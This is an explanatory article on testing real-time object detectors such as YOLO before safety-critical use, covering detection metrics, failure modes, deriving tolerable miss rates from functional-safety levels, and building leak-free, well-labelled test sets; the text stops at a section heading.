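# Testing real-time object detectors such as YOLO before safety-critical use

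## What a real-time detector outputs and how it can fail

A real-time object detector is a neural network that finds certain kinds of objects in a camera image, fast enough for a machine to act on the result. For each object, it outputs a rectangle around the object (a bounding box), a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The best-known family is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). Real-time detectors can help stop a car, train, crane or robot arm before it hits somebody.

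Developers usually compare detectors on public collections of photographs. A safety evaluation has the narrower aim of estimating how often, under stated conditions, a machine will fail to react in time to a person in its path. The evaluator needs to know how the detector turns a camera image into final boxes, because it can miss a person at several steps.

### From image to boxes

YOLO models are one-stage detectors, so they produce all their boxes in a single pass through the network. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region, which usually takes longer. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the YOLO design, which ran at 45 images per second.

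YOLO26, the current model from the company Ultralytics, can process a 640 × 640 pixel photograph of a warehouse aisle. Its convolutional layers slide small filters across the image and turn the pixels into grids of numbers called feature maps. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and deeper ones to larger shapes such as a head or a pair of legs. The detector makes its predictions on three grids, a fine one of 80 × 80 cells for small objects and coarser ones of 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells for larger objects. Each of the 8,400 cells in these grids yields one candidate box, with four numbers for its position and size and one score for every class in the detector's list.

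Nearly all of the 8,400 candidates cover floor, shelves or wall. The software discards every candidate whose best score is below the confidence threshold, which the user sets. The live demonstration on Ultralytics' YOLO26 page starts at 0.25. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more people. The score ranks the candidates, but a score of 0.25 does not necessarily mean a one-in-four chance that a person is there. Only a test can establish how often boxes with a given score are right.

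One worker typically produces several candidate boxes above the threshold, because neighbouring cells respond to the same body. Most detectors remove the surplus with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes every other box of that class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the best remaining box. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two equally tall boxes, each 100 pixels wide and one shifted 20 pixels to the side, share a strip 80 pixels wide and together cover a width of 120 pixels, so their IoU is 0.67.

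NMS treats two heavily overlapping boxes as the same object, which is often wrong in a crowd. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) explains that the suppression has to be wide enough to remove every duplicate but narrow enough to keep the box of the next person. In *NMS by Representative Region*, Huang, Ge and colleagues (2020) measured how many correct boxes NMS would remove from the output of a perfect detector. They took the exact boxes of the 99,481 people in the validation images of CrowdHuman, a collection of crowded scenes, and applied NMS with an IoU threshold of 0.5. Only 90,232 boxes remained, a loss of more than 9 percent. A threshold of 0.7 cut the loss to about 1 percent, but with a real detector it also lets through more duplicates and false boxes. Losing a box may be harmless when two workers walk towards a forklift one behind the other, because the remaining box is enough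 to stop the truck. It is dangerous if the remaining box belongs to someone clear of the truck's path and the removed box belongs to someone in it.

YOLO26 also has an output branch that needs no NMS. During training, the software pairs each true object with exactly one candidate, so the network learns to give neighbouring candidates low scores. This branch outputs at most 300 boxes per image. Without the fixed deletion rule, the network must separate close neighbours by its own scores, and a benchmark average does not show how well it does this for a half-hidden person.

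An evaluator should record which branch ran in the test. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents the NMS-free branch as the default, but the company's November 2026 documentation makes the NMS branch the default because it is slightly more accurate. The paper adds that some on-board software lacks an operation the NMS-free branch needs, and the export tool then switches to the NMS branch automatically. A team could therefore test one branch and install the other. The choice also affects timing, because NMS takes longer when the scene is crowded (Chakrabarty, 2026, *YOLO26*).

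### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the warehouse image shows four workers, and an annotator has drawn a true box around each. The evaluator goes through the detector's "person" boxes from the highest score down. A box counts as correct, a true positive, if its IoU with a still-unmatched worker's true box is at least 0.5.

| Score | What the box covers | IoU with the true box | Result at a confidence threshold of 0.25 |
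|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Worker A | 0.85 | True positive |
| 0.81 | Worker B | 0.70 | True positive |
| 0.64 | Worker A again | 0.55 | False alarm (duplicate) |
| 0.55 | A coat on a hook | 0 | False alarm (phantom) |
| 0.40 | Worker C | 0.60 | True positive |
| 0.18 | Worker D, crouching | 0.65 | Discarded, so worker D is a miss |

Precision is the share of output boxes that are correct, here 3 of 5, or 60 percent. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, here 3 of 4, or 75 percent. A miss (false negative) lowers recall, and a false alarm (false positive) lowers precision.

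Object detection has no usable count of true negatives, which in medical testing are the healthy patients whom the test correctly clears. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, by Padilla, Netto and da Silva, explains that any image has an unlimited number of boxes that a detector should not output. Even if box corners may fall only on whole pixels, a 640 × 640 image has room for about 42 billion different rectangles. A detector that output 300 boxes, all wrong, would still be right about more than 99.9999 percent of the rectangles. Evaluators can instead count false alarms per image, per hour or per kilometre.

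Precision and recall both change with the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) summarises them over all thresholds. The evaluator ranks the boxes by score, computes precision and recall after each one, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Benchmarks keep low-scoring boxes in this ranking, so the crouching worker's box now counts. After the last row, recall is 4 of 4 and precision is 4 of 6. The usual rule assigns each recall level the highest precision found at that level or any higher one. This gives a precision of 1 for the first two workers and 0.67 for the other two, which average to an AP of 0.83. That AP is fairly high, but a machine with its threshold at 0.25 would still receive no box for worker D.

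Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. At a threshold of 0.75, only worker A's first box would pass, and AP for the warehouse image would drop to 0.25, although a forklift could brake just as well for the looser boxes. Tools also calculate AP differently. For one set of 24 detections, Padilla and colleagues got 24.56 percent with one accepted method and 26.84 percent with another.

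### The YOLO versions and their rivals

The YOLO line began with a 2016 conference paper by Redmon and colleagues. YOLOv2 added anchor boxes, preset shapes that the network adjusts to fit an object, and YOLOv3 (2018) made predictions on several grids to catch small objects. Ultralytics released YOLOv5 in 2020 and dropped the preset shapes with YOLOv8 in 2023. Other groups have also used the name. The Chinese company Meituan made YOLOv6, and Tsinghua University made YOLOv10, which introduced NMS-free output to the line in 2024. A higher version number therefore doesn't guarantee a shared design or maker. On COCO, Padilla and colleagues list an mAP of 21.6 for YOLOv2 and 33.0 for YOLOv3. YOLO26, released in January 2026, scores from 40.9 for its smallest model to 57.5 for its largest with NMS, and from 40.1 to 56.9 without. The speeds Ultralytics publishes beside these scores are for the NMS-free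 branch, so the highest accuracy and the published speed come from different configurations.

*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2026) gives preliminary scores of 42.3 to 60.4 for a successor, YOLO27. In November 2026 Ultralytics had not yet set a launch date or released the model's weights, the learned numbers that outsiders need in order to check the scores.

YOLO's main rivals use transformers, the network design behind large language models. RT-DETR, D-FINE, DEIM and RF-DETR start from a fixed set of "queries", each of which yields at most one object, so they need no NMS. The larger YOLO27 models do the same. Jocher and colleagues acknowledge that these rivals have narrowed the accuracy gap, but say many rely on operations or fixed image sizes that make them harder to install on varied hardware. Jocher and colleagues are competitors, but a team can check their claim on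 its own device. All these models output boxes, classes and scores, so they can be evaluated in the same way. A lead of two points in mAP is weak evidence for a safety use because COCO gives giraffes and toothbrushes the same weight as people.

### Ways to fail

A missed person is the plainest failure, and Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced misses to the parts of the detector that caused them. They distinguished five causes:

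- no candidate box covers the object;
- the network shifts a good candidate off the object;
- the classifier takes the object for another class;
- the classifier takes the object for background;
- NMS deletes a well-placed box in favour of a badly placed one with a higher score.

One study tested two older detectors, the two-stage Faster R-CNN and the one-stage RetinaNet, with an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a confidence threshold of 0.3. RetinaNet missed 32.7 percent of the 36,335 objects in the COCO test images. In 78 percent of those misses, a candidate box lay on the object, but the classifier scored it as background. On images from robots exploring underground, the share was almost 95 percent.

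So in the typical miss, as with worker D, the detector produces a box but scores it too low. Miller and colleagues did not test YOLO, but they did test RetinaNet, which also scores a dense grid of candidates in one pass, so the pattern probably applies to YOLO too. The main cause can change with the setting. When a humanoid robot's camera viewed household objects from odd angles, the leading cause of misses was confusion with another class. Jocher and colleagues found a separate problem with very small objects. The usual training method for recent YOLO models could leave an object smaller than the finest grid spacing without a matching candidate, so the network learned nothing from it. YOLO26 changes the matching to prevent this.

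A wrong class can matter as much as a missed object. If a machine stops only for the class "person", it won't stop for a worker labelled "chair". Objects outside the detector's list of classes are a harder case. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, 2020) reports that detectors often assign them to a known class with high confidence. A fallen load may be labelled a car, or get no box.

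Many tests miss badly placed boxes. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a box of the right size can be a third of a person's width to one side and count as correct. If a system estimates distance from the bottom edge of the box, an error of a few pixels can change the estimated distance to a far-off person by metres. Duplicate boxes are mostly harmless to braking, but they can cause errors in software that counts or tracks people. Phantom boxes, such as the one on the coat, cause needless stops.

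Two further failures do not show up in single images. Detections can flicker, appearing in one frame and vanishing in the next. If a system brakes only after three consecutive detections, to avoid reacting to false ones, a detector that misses a pedestrian in every third frame will never trigger the brakes, even though its recall is 67 percent. The output can also be correct but late. During a delay of a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres.

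How much each failure matters depends on the machine. In a car's emergency braking system, a miss, a late box or flicker in the last second or two can kill a pedestrian. A phantom is also dangerous because it can make the car brake hard when the road ahead is clear, which the driver behind does not expect.

A driverless train may need hundreds of metres to stop, so its detector has to find people while they are only a few pixels tall, and the main danger is that it misses small objects. Box position matters more than it does on the road, because people legitimately stand on platforms and beside the line, and a slightly shifted box can wrongly place a person on or off the track. A false stop seldom injures anyone, but it delays other trains, and frequent false stops put pressure on the operator to raise the confidence threshold.

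Cranes, forklifts and robots operate close to workers, who may be crouching, carrying loads or hidden behind pallets. Missed detections and wrong classes are therefore the main concerns. A single unnecessary stop does little harm, but if a machine keeps stopping for false detections, such as coats on hooks, its crew may switch the detector off.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Any of these failures can occur with every part in working order. Safety engineers therefore distinguish faults from functional insufficiencies, which the standards for road vehicles cover in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 respectively. A fault is a departure from the design, such as a loose camera cable, a memory error that corrupts the network's weights, or a software bug that keeps feeding the detector the same old frame. A functional insufficiency is a limit of the design itself. In the calculation by Huang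 and colleagues, for example, the boxes were perfect and NMS worked as designed, but the output still missed 9 percent of the people.

Hardware failures and insufficiencies need different remedies. A second computer running the same detector on the same image protects against a breakdown of the first. It doesn't help detect the crouching worker, because both copies give that candidate a score of 0.18. Hardware self-checks won't catch this miss either. To find insufficiencies, evaluators have to run the detector on camera images of crouching workers, crowds and scenes from unusual viewpoints, and count the misses.

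Some causes can be either faults or insufficiencies, depending on the design. Mud on the lens is a fault if the design assumes a clean lens, and an insufficiency if the machine is supposed to work on a muddy site. The team has to decide how to classify such causes, or each group of testers may leave them to the other.

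## Turning a hazard into a number the detector must meet

The acceptable number of misses depends on what the machine does after a miss, how often people enter its path and what else protects them. Safety engineers therefore derive the detector's requirements from the possible harm. They state the detector's role and conditions of use, analyse what a miss and a false alarm could cause, set a tolerable rate for the harm, and allocate part of that rate to the detector.

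### The detector's role and operating conditions

A detector may advise an operator, back up another protective device such as a laser scanner, or be the only thing that stops the machine. Its role can change the requirement by several orders of magnitude. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses an aircraft system that uses a camera to detect No Entry signs while the plane taxis. The system can also brake the aircraft automatically, but the analysis covers only its alerts to the crew. Because the pilots watch for the signs themselves and remain the main protection, the safety assessment rates a faulty alert as a minor hazard and allows one in 1,000 flight hours.

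The detector's stated role has to match how people use the machine. If a crane driver cannot see the ground behind the load and relies on the camera, the detector is the only protection for anyone in that area, even if the manual lists it as an aid.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written list of conditions in which the system should work. For a warehouse truck, it might give the lighting, the top speed, the camera height, and the postures and clothing of people nearby. Excluding a condition narrows the detector's task, but something must then keep the machine from running in that condition. For example, a car restricted to daylight needs a way to stop or hand over control at dusk.

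Pai adds that the ODD should describe how often each kind of input occurs, because the probability of failure depends on those frequencies. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 1,000 crouching workers and detects everyone else. It misses 1 encounter in 100,000 if crouching workers make up 1 percent of encounters, but the same detector misses 1 in 10,000 if they make up 10 percent.

### What a miss and a false alarm can cause

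In a hazard analysis, the team works out what the machine would do after each possible wrong output, who could be hurt and how badly. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) turns the results into requirements on the whole vehicle. If a miss is hazardous, the vehicle must avoid a collision in a given scenario, and if a false alarm is hazardous, it must avoid unnecessary hard braking.

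Some missed detections are harmless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software, which links detections from one frame to the next, loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. In this example, a miss counts as hazardous only if it falls within a marked region of interest.

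*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) splits the rate of a hazard into how often the triggering condition occurs and how likely the system is to behave hazardously when it does. For misses, the triggering condition is the presence of a person or object. For needless emergency braking, it is a false collision prediction, which matters only if the braking logic acts on it. A team can estimate the two factors separately, for example by counting encounters in site records and misses in staged trials.

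Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so both need a limit. For laser-based detection of cars, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) calls for a second target, on missed objects, in any safety argument that relies on such a threshold. The limit on false alarms can also be demanding. If a warehouse truck may make one false stop per eight-hour shift and its camera takes 30 images per second, the system may make that mistake only once in 864,000 images.

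### Integrity levels and performance levels

Setting a tolerable rate takes social as well as technical judgement. For workers in large industrial plants in the UK, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a maximum tolerable risk of death of 1 in 1,000 per year and a target of 1 in 1 million.

Machine builders usually work with standard levels instead. IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines safety integrity levels (SIL), and ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels (PL) for machinery. A risk assessment determines the level a safety function needs, based on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the safety function unable to protect anyone.

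| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | None |
| b | 3 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to 3 in 1 million | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 |

For functions that rarely act, IEC 61508 sets limits per use instead of per hour. ISO 26262 has a separate scale for road vehicles, which runs from QM (ordinary quality management) through ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level.

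Achieving a performance level requires more than a low failure rate. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) lists the other factors, including the degree of redundancy, the share of dangerous failures that the system itself detects, and resistance to a single cause that disables several parts at once.

The limit covers the whole safety function, from sensing the person to stopping the machine, so it applies to the sum of the parts' hourly rates of dangerous failure. In a Siemens emergency-stop circuit that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, the part that detects the button press contributes about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours and the controller contributes 5. A camera-based stop function needs a similar breakdown that includes the detector's misses.

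### From an hourly limit to misses per encounter

Suppose a driverless warehouse truck meets a person in its path 20 times an hour and stops only if the detector reports that person in time. The risk assessment calls for level d, so the truck may fail dangerously at most once in 1 million hours. If the detector receives the whole allowance, then

permitted miss probability per encounter = hourly limit ÷ encounters per hour = 0.000001 ÷ 20 = 0.00000005.

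The detector may miss at most 5 in 100 million encounters, so it must succeed in 99.999995 percent of them. That is far higher than any detector's recall on single images. If brake and controller failures take up a fifth of the allowance, the detector's limit falls to 4 in 100 million.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) takes the same formula from IEC TS 62998-1 (2019), a technical specification for sensors that protect people, and applies it to machine learning. In its example, a sensor for a SIL 3 function may fail in at most 2.5 of every 100 million demands. That figure matches a limit of one failure per 10 million hours with four demands an hour. With 20 demands an hour, the same limit would permit only 0.5 failures per 100 million demands, so a team should count the demands at its own site before it adopts a published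 figure.

The team should also check what the limit means for one person. A truck that runs 2,000 hours a year and just meets the limit would miss somebody about once in 500 years. If every miss were fatal and always involved the same worker, that worker's risk would be 2 in 1,000 per year, twice the UK maximum. Level d could still be acceptable if the truck is slow and light enough that few collisions kill, but the team has to show this in the hazard analysis.

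### When the detector only warns a driver

Now suppose the truck has a driver, who would overlook one person in 1,000 unaided, and the detector only sounds a warning. A collision then requires both the driver and the detector to miss the same person, so the detector may miss 5 in 100,000 encounters, a limit 1,000 times looser than without a driver.

The looser limit needs evidence of how often drivers overlook people. If drivers on this site overlook one person in 100, there will be ten times the tolerable number of collisions with the same detector. Drivers may also look less carefully once they trust the warning, so the team should measure this rate with the system fitted.

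The calculation also assumes that the driver acts on every warning in time. If drivers who have overlooked somebody fail to respond to one warning in 1,000, those failures alone cause one collision in every million encounters. That rate is 20 times the limit, and a better detector cannot reduce it.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the driver and the detector fail independently, but low sun can cause both to miss a person. Suppose 1 percent of encounters take place in low sun, where the driver overlooks one person in 20 and the detector misses one in 200, and suppose the detector misses nobody in other light. The detector's overall miss rate is still 5 in 100,000, and the driver's can still be one in 1,000. Yet both fail together in 2.5 of every million encounters, 50 times the limit. The same problem arises when a detector backs up another sensor.

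### Requirements for pedestrians at a crossing

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) derived five requirements for a detector from the requirement that a self-driving car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The car's camera takes 30 images per second, and its ODD is UK roads in daylight and variable weather. To keep the example simple, they assumed that nobody steps into the road elsewhere, and they set aside the hazard of unnecessary stops.

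| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians on or within a metre of the crossing when the car is 50 metres away | The car needs about 50 metres to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road |
| Miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 of 5 frames | Computing power is limited, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame |
| Place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position | This leaves a sufficient safety margin |
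| Perform as required in every situation within the ODD | Outside the ODD, the car switches to a fail-safe or manual mode |
| Perform as required despite defined component failures | Parts degrade, for example when a lens becomes scratched |

A reviewer can check each number because it comes with a reason. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking slows a car by 20 km/h every second. At that rate, a car travelling at 60 km/h stops in three seconds and 25 metres, half the 50 metres they give. The other 25 metres would allow 1.5 seconds for detection and for the brakes to respond, which is plausible, but their explanation does not mention this allowance.

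Gauerhof and colleagues then wrote 14 requirements for the data, such as including distant and partly hidden pedestrians, and checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, against them. JAAD fell short, partly because most of its pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. A detector trained on it had an average miss rate of 29 percent for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, and 47 percent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. These rates are averaged over several false-alarm levels, so they are not directly comparable with the limit of one miss in five frames. The team lacked the software to test that limit.

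The requirements also do not specify a tolerable failure rate, which would be the share of approaches to a crossing in which the detector may break the one-in-five rule. Pai notes that Gauerhof and colleagues give only a limited explanation of how their values follow from safety objectives.

### From encounters to single images

Pai's method for the aircraft sign detector derives a requirement for the detector from the hazard. It begins with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a hazard. The original safety assessment started from the limit of one faulty alert in 1,000 flight hours and allocated 4 failures in 10,000 flights to missed signs. An average flight passes two signs, so the limit for each taxi operation is half of this, or 2 in 10,000.

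The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. The system therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more. If *p* is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, the probability of failure is the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of

C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*),

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is 12.4 percent. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent, which gives about 5 failures in 100,000. A recall of 90 percent on single images can thus be enough for a far stricter limit on the whole encounter.

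Successive video images look almost alike, however, so misses tend to come in runs. In the extreme case, a detector misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and finds the rest in every image. It meets the 10 percent requirement for each image, but it never detects one sign in ten, which is 500 times the tolerable rate. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, and defends the formula only as a way to set requirements. The team must then test real image sequences against both the limit per image and the limit for the whole taxi operation. The limit for the whole operation should therefore be binding, and the limit per image a guide for the developers.

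### Do hardware failure rates fit perception misses?

Engineers defined the hourly rates mainly for random hardware failures, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. For software, safety standards generally prescribe a careful development process instead of a failure rate. Morikawa and Matsubara believe that current functional safety standards do not allow a design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements, and every detector has such a probability.

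Some researchers object that the rates measure something other than misses. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016), on farm robots, suggests that the levels concern functional safety, not performance, and so do not apply directly to detection algorithms. Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, also reject the hardware measure, because one sensor serves several tasks and several sensors share one task. They propose a separate "functional reliability", which combines recall, precision and box overlap for each band of distances. They do not say how to weight these three parts or what score would be safe, so their measure cannot yet replace a tolerable rate.

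Misses are also systematic. The same image always produces the same miss, and a detector that fails on crouching workers will keep failing on them. Pai argues that even a fully deterministic detector has a long-run failure probability, because images arrive with certain frequencies. This holds as long as the mix of conditions stays the same, but a rate measured in one warehouse may be wrong for another.

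Numerical limits on detection have some precedent. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the part of IEC 61496 that covers laser scanners and similar devices for protecting people, includes a minimum probability of detection. However, it excludes outdoor use and complex classification of objects, the main reasons for using a camera detector. The 2026 draft of IEC 62998-1, which would replace the 2019 specification, has a wider scope. According to the draft, general functional safety standards give too little guidance on sensors that fail to detect a person in certain environments. The draft sets limits for such losses of detection and links its sensor classes to SIL and PL.

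*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) calculates a dangerous failure rate for a robot system that uses YOLO26 to locate a worker's joints and then predicts the worker's movements. The team multiplied the number of safety checks per hour, 900,000, by the probability of a wrong prediction and the probability that a wrong prediction leads to dangerous contact. About 1.3 percent of predictions were wrong, but when the team simulated those errors at 265 billion random positions around the robot, four led to dangerous contact. The resulting upper bound was 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, just within the limit for level d.

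Thumm and colleagues call this result necessary but not sufficient for level d, since their system has a single channel with no hardware redundancy. The test recordings also came from one person, so the bound may not hold for other people's movements. A team can use the hourly limit to set how many misses to allow, but it should state the conditions under which it measured the rate and meet the level's hardware and software requirements separately.

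## Building the test set

A limit on misses is useful only if the team can measure misses on images like those the machine will encounter. Developers usually divide their labelled images into three parts. They train the detector on the training set, use the validation set to choose a version and a confidence threshold, and evaluate the finished detector on the test set. Public datasets rarely match one machine's ODD, so a safety team normally has to record and label its own test images.

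### Four properties and their checks

Gauerhof and colleagues sorted their 14 data requirements for the pedestrian crossing under four properties: the data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the same four to a YOLO model that finds traffic signs on UK roads. (ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles.)

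| Property | Check | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant: the images show what the machine's own camera will see | Compare the camera, its mounting, the places and the people with the ODD | JAAD, the driving videos, has no UK crossings and nobody with an umbrella. The sign images came from Germany, so the team removed signs that the UK does not use |
| Complete: every condition in the ODD appears | Count the images for each condition and combination | JAAD has no fog, no sunset and no running pedestrians. The sign images had too little heavy rain |
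| Balanced: rare cases appear often enough | Count the images for each class and feature | Wildlife warnings were scarce and speed limits too common |
| Accurate: every object has a correct, tight box | Have a second person inspect a random sample | JAAD's makers do not describe how they checked their boxes |

Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins lists six features, such as rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each, and asks for images of every viable combination. That could mean up to 1,728 combinations, so most teams will have to use the hazard analysis to pick the most dangerous ones.

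Class balance matters mainly for training. Hawkins wants equal numbers of each sign in the development data but not in the final test data, where the team adds extra images of difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. These extra images push the overall miss rate above the rate on site, because the overall rate depends on how often each kind of case occurs. The team should therefore score groups such as crouching workers separately, then weight each group's miss rate by how often that group occurs on site.

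### Near-identical frames in training and test data

A camera that takes 30 images per second records almost the same scene over and over. If a developer shuffles the frames and sets aside a random tenth for testing, nearly every test frame closely matches one in the training set. This overlap is called data leakage, and it means the detector can score well by memorising the scene.

In *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris*, Grimmer, Wenger and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of splitting images for YOLO models that detect floating litter from two fixed river cameras. They first split 6,013 images at random. They then grouped images of the same scene, placed each group entirely in the training, validation or test set, and retrained the models. Recall fell from 89 to 51 percent for a small YOLOv8 model and from 94 to 53 percent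 for a larger YOLOv11 model.

The grouped test set had about twice the share of driftwood and other natural debris as the other test set, and such debris is harder to detect. That does not explain the whole drop, because YOLOv8's miss rate on man-made litter alone rose from 3 to 37 percent. Even the grouped split may overstate performance, since all the litter images came from a single day and the same two cameras.

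Leakage does not always raise the score. *WasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for waste detection, reports that removing 26 test images with exact copies in the training or validation data raised the mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 slightly, from 0.914 to 0.926. The check detected only identical images, so near-identical frames from the same fixed camera may remain.

To find near-duplicates, a team can compute a short code, called a perceptual hash, that changes little when the image changes little. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, uses 64-bit codes and groups images whose codes differ from that of a central image in at most six bits. It then calculates

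leakage rate = test images with a group mate in the training set ÷ all test images.

A random split had a leakage rate of 75 percent, and a split by group had none. Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, grouped drone images by recording and by similarity of neural network features, which cut leakage by 98.5 percent compared with a random split. Removing duplicates afterwards can greatly shrink the training set, which fell from 8,561 images to 2,922 in *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (2026).

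Similarity checks also overlook some links. One engineer told Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, about recordings of the same place from opposite directions, which show the same scene but share few pixels. The team should therefore split the data by origin before it runs any similarity check:

- Splitting by recording keeps neighbouring frames together.
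- Splitting by day also separates the clothes, weather and stacked goods of one shift from those of another.
- Splitting by site also separates the background, the lamps and most of the workforce.

A detector meant for new sites needs to be tested on sites that contributed no training images. *Rohbau3D-Semantics* (2026), which presents laser scans of buildings under construction, reserves two of its 14 sites for testing but warns that two sites cannot represent the variety of construction work. A detector for one fixed crane can be trained on images from that crane's site, provided the test recordings come from later days.

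Published training and test splits need the same scrutiny. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) found that WoodScape, a dataset of car-camera images for detecting dirty lenses, splits runs of seven or eight consecutive frames between its training and test folders. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2 contain the same places in their training and test data, and map-building models score significantly lower when researchers separate the places. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that about 3 percent of COCO's 2017 validation images have a near-identical copy in its training data.

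### Who should hold the final test set

A test set loses value each time a team uses it to make a decision. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a detector on the same 400 encounters, and every version would miss 5 percent of people in the long run. A typical version would miss 20 people in the test, but the best would miss only about 12 by chance. The team would pick that version and report a miss rate of 3 percent, although it is no better than the others. Similar versions tend to miss the same people, which makes the underestimate smaller but does not eliminate it.

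Developers should compare versions of the model on data other than the final test set. In Hawkins's example, developers choose a model using an internal test set, and people outside the development team create the final test set. Babu and colleagues interviewed ten car-industry engineers. One recommended an unchanging evaluation set from completely different locations than the training data. Another traced data leakage to constantly re-splitting the data, which left no valid test set.

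The holder of the final set, such as a separate safety department or an outside assessor, should run the test, log every run and prevent the developers from seeing the images. If the detector fails, the developers need to see the misses to correct them. The recordings they are shown then become development data, and the holder has to collect new ones for the next final test.

### How label errors limit the result

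A test cannot reliably measure a miss rate lower than the error rate of its labels. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 workers, and the annotators overlook ten of them and mistakenly label five posters or mannequins as people. A perfect detector ignores these five, so it appears to miss 0.5 percent of people. The ten unlabelled workers can make the miss rate look too low, because they are probably hard to see and the detector may miss them too, but the test doesn't count those misses. With these labels, nobody could show that a detector misses only 1 person in 10,000.

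Reviewing every counted miss will reveal the mannequins that annotators labelled as people, and reviewing the false alarms will reveal workers the detector found but the annotators overlooked. To find people both missed, the team needs another source, such as a second annotator who has not seen the first labels, neighbouring video frames, or a log of where people stood in a staged trial.

Consistent labelling errors are worse than random ones because if annotators always skip seated workers, the detector learns to ignore them and the test never exposes the problem. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) calls for written labelling guidelines for a driverless train's track detector, along with a knowledge test for annotators, human review of a fixed share of labels and an automatic search for suspect labels. Without clear guidelines, one annotator might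 mark only the metal rails and another the whole track. The paper also suggests training one model on accurate labels and another on deliberately altered ones, to measure how much label errors matter. It leaves each project to decide what share of labels to review and how large a difference between the two models to accept.

Loosely drawn label boxes can also make a test count correct detections as misses. Gauerhof and colleagues require each label box to contain the whole pedestrian and to be at most 10 percent larger than the tightest possible box in any dimension. A detection that fits the pedestrian exactly then has an IoU of at least 0.82 with the label. If the label is 50 percent too wide and 50 percent too tall, the IoU falls to 0.44, and a test with a threshold of 0.5 counts the detection as a miss.

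Annotators need an explicit rule for labeling partly hidden people. They can draw a box around the visible part or around the estimated whole body. If a pallet hides the lower 60 percent of a worker, a detection of the visible part has an IoU of only 0.4 with a whole-body label, even though that detection would be enough to stop a truck. If annotators record both boxes, the evaluator can accept a match with either.

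Many datasets also contain "ignore" regions, where neither misses nor false alarms count toward the score. These regions are appropriate for reflections, posters and distant crowds that the machine need not react to, but they are dangerous when annotators use them for anyone who is hard to see. Suppose a detector misses 18 of 900 clearly visible workers and 40 of 100 heavily hidden ones. Its miss rate is 5.8 percent, but if the hidden workers are in ignore regions, the measured rate drops to 2 percent. The team should decide whom to ignore by whether the machine must react to them, and publish the number of people it excluded.

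### Slices for workers and pedestrians

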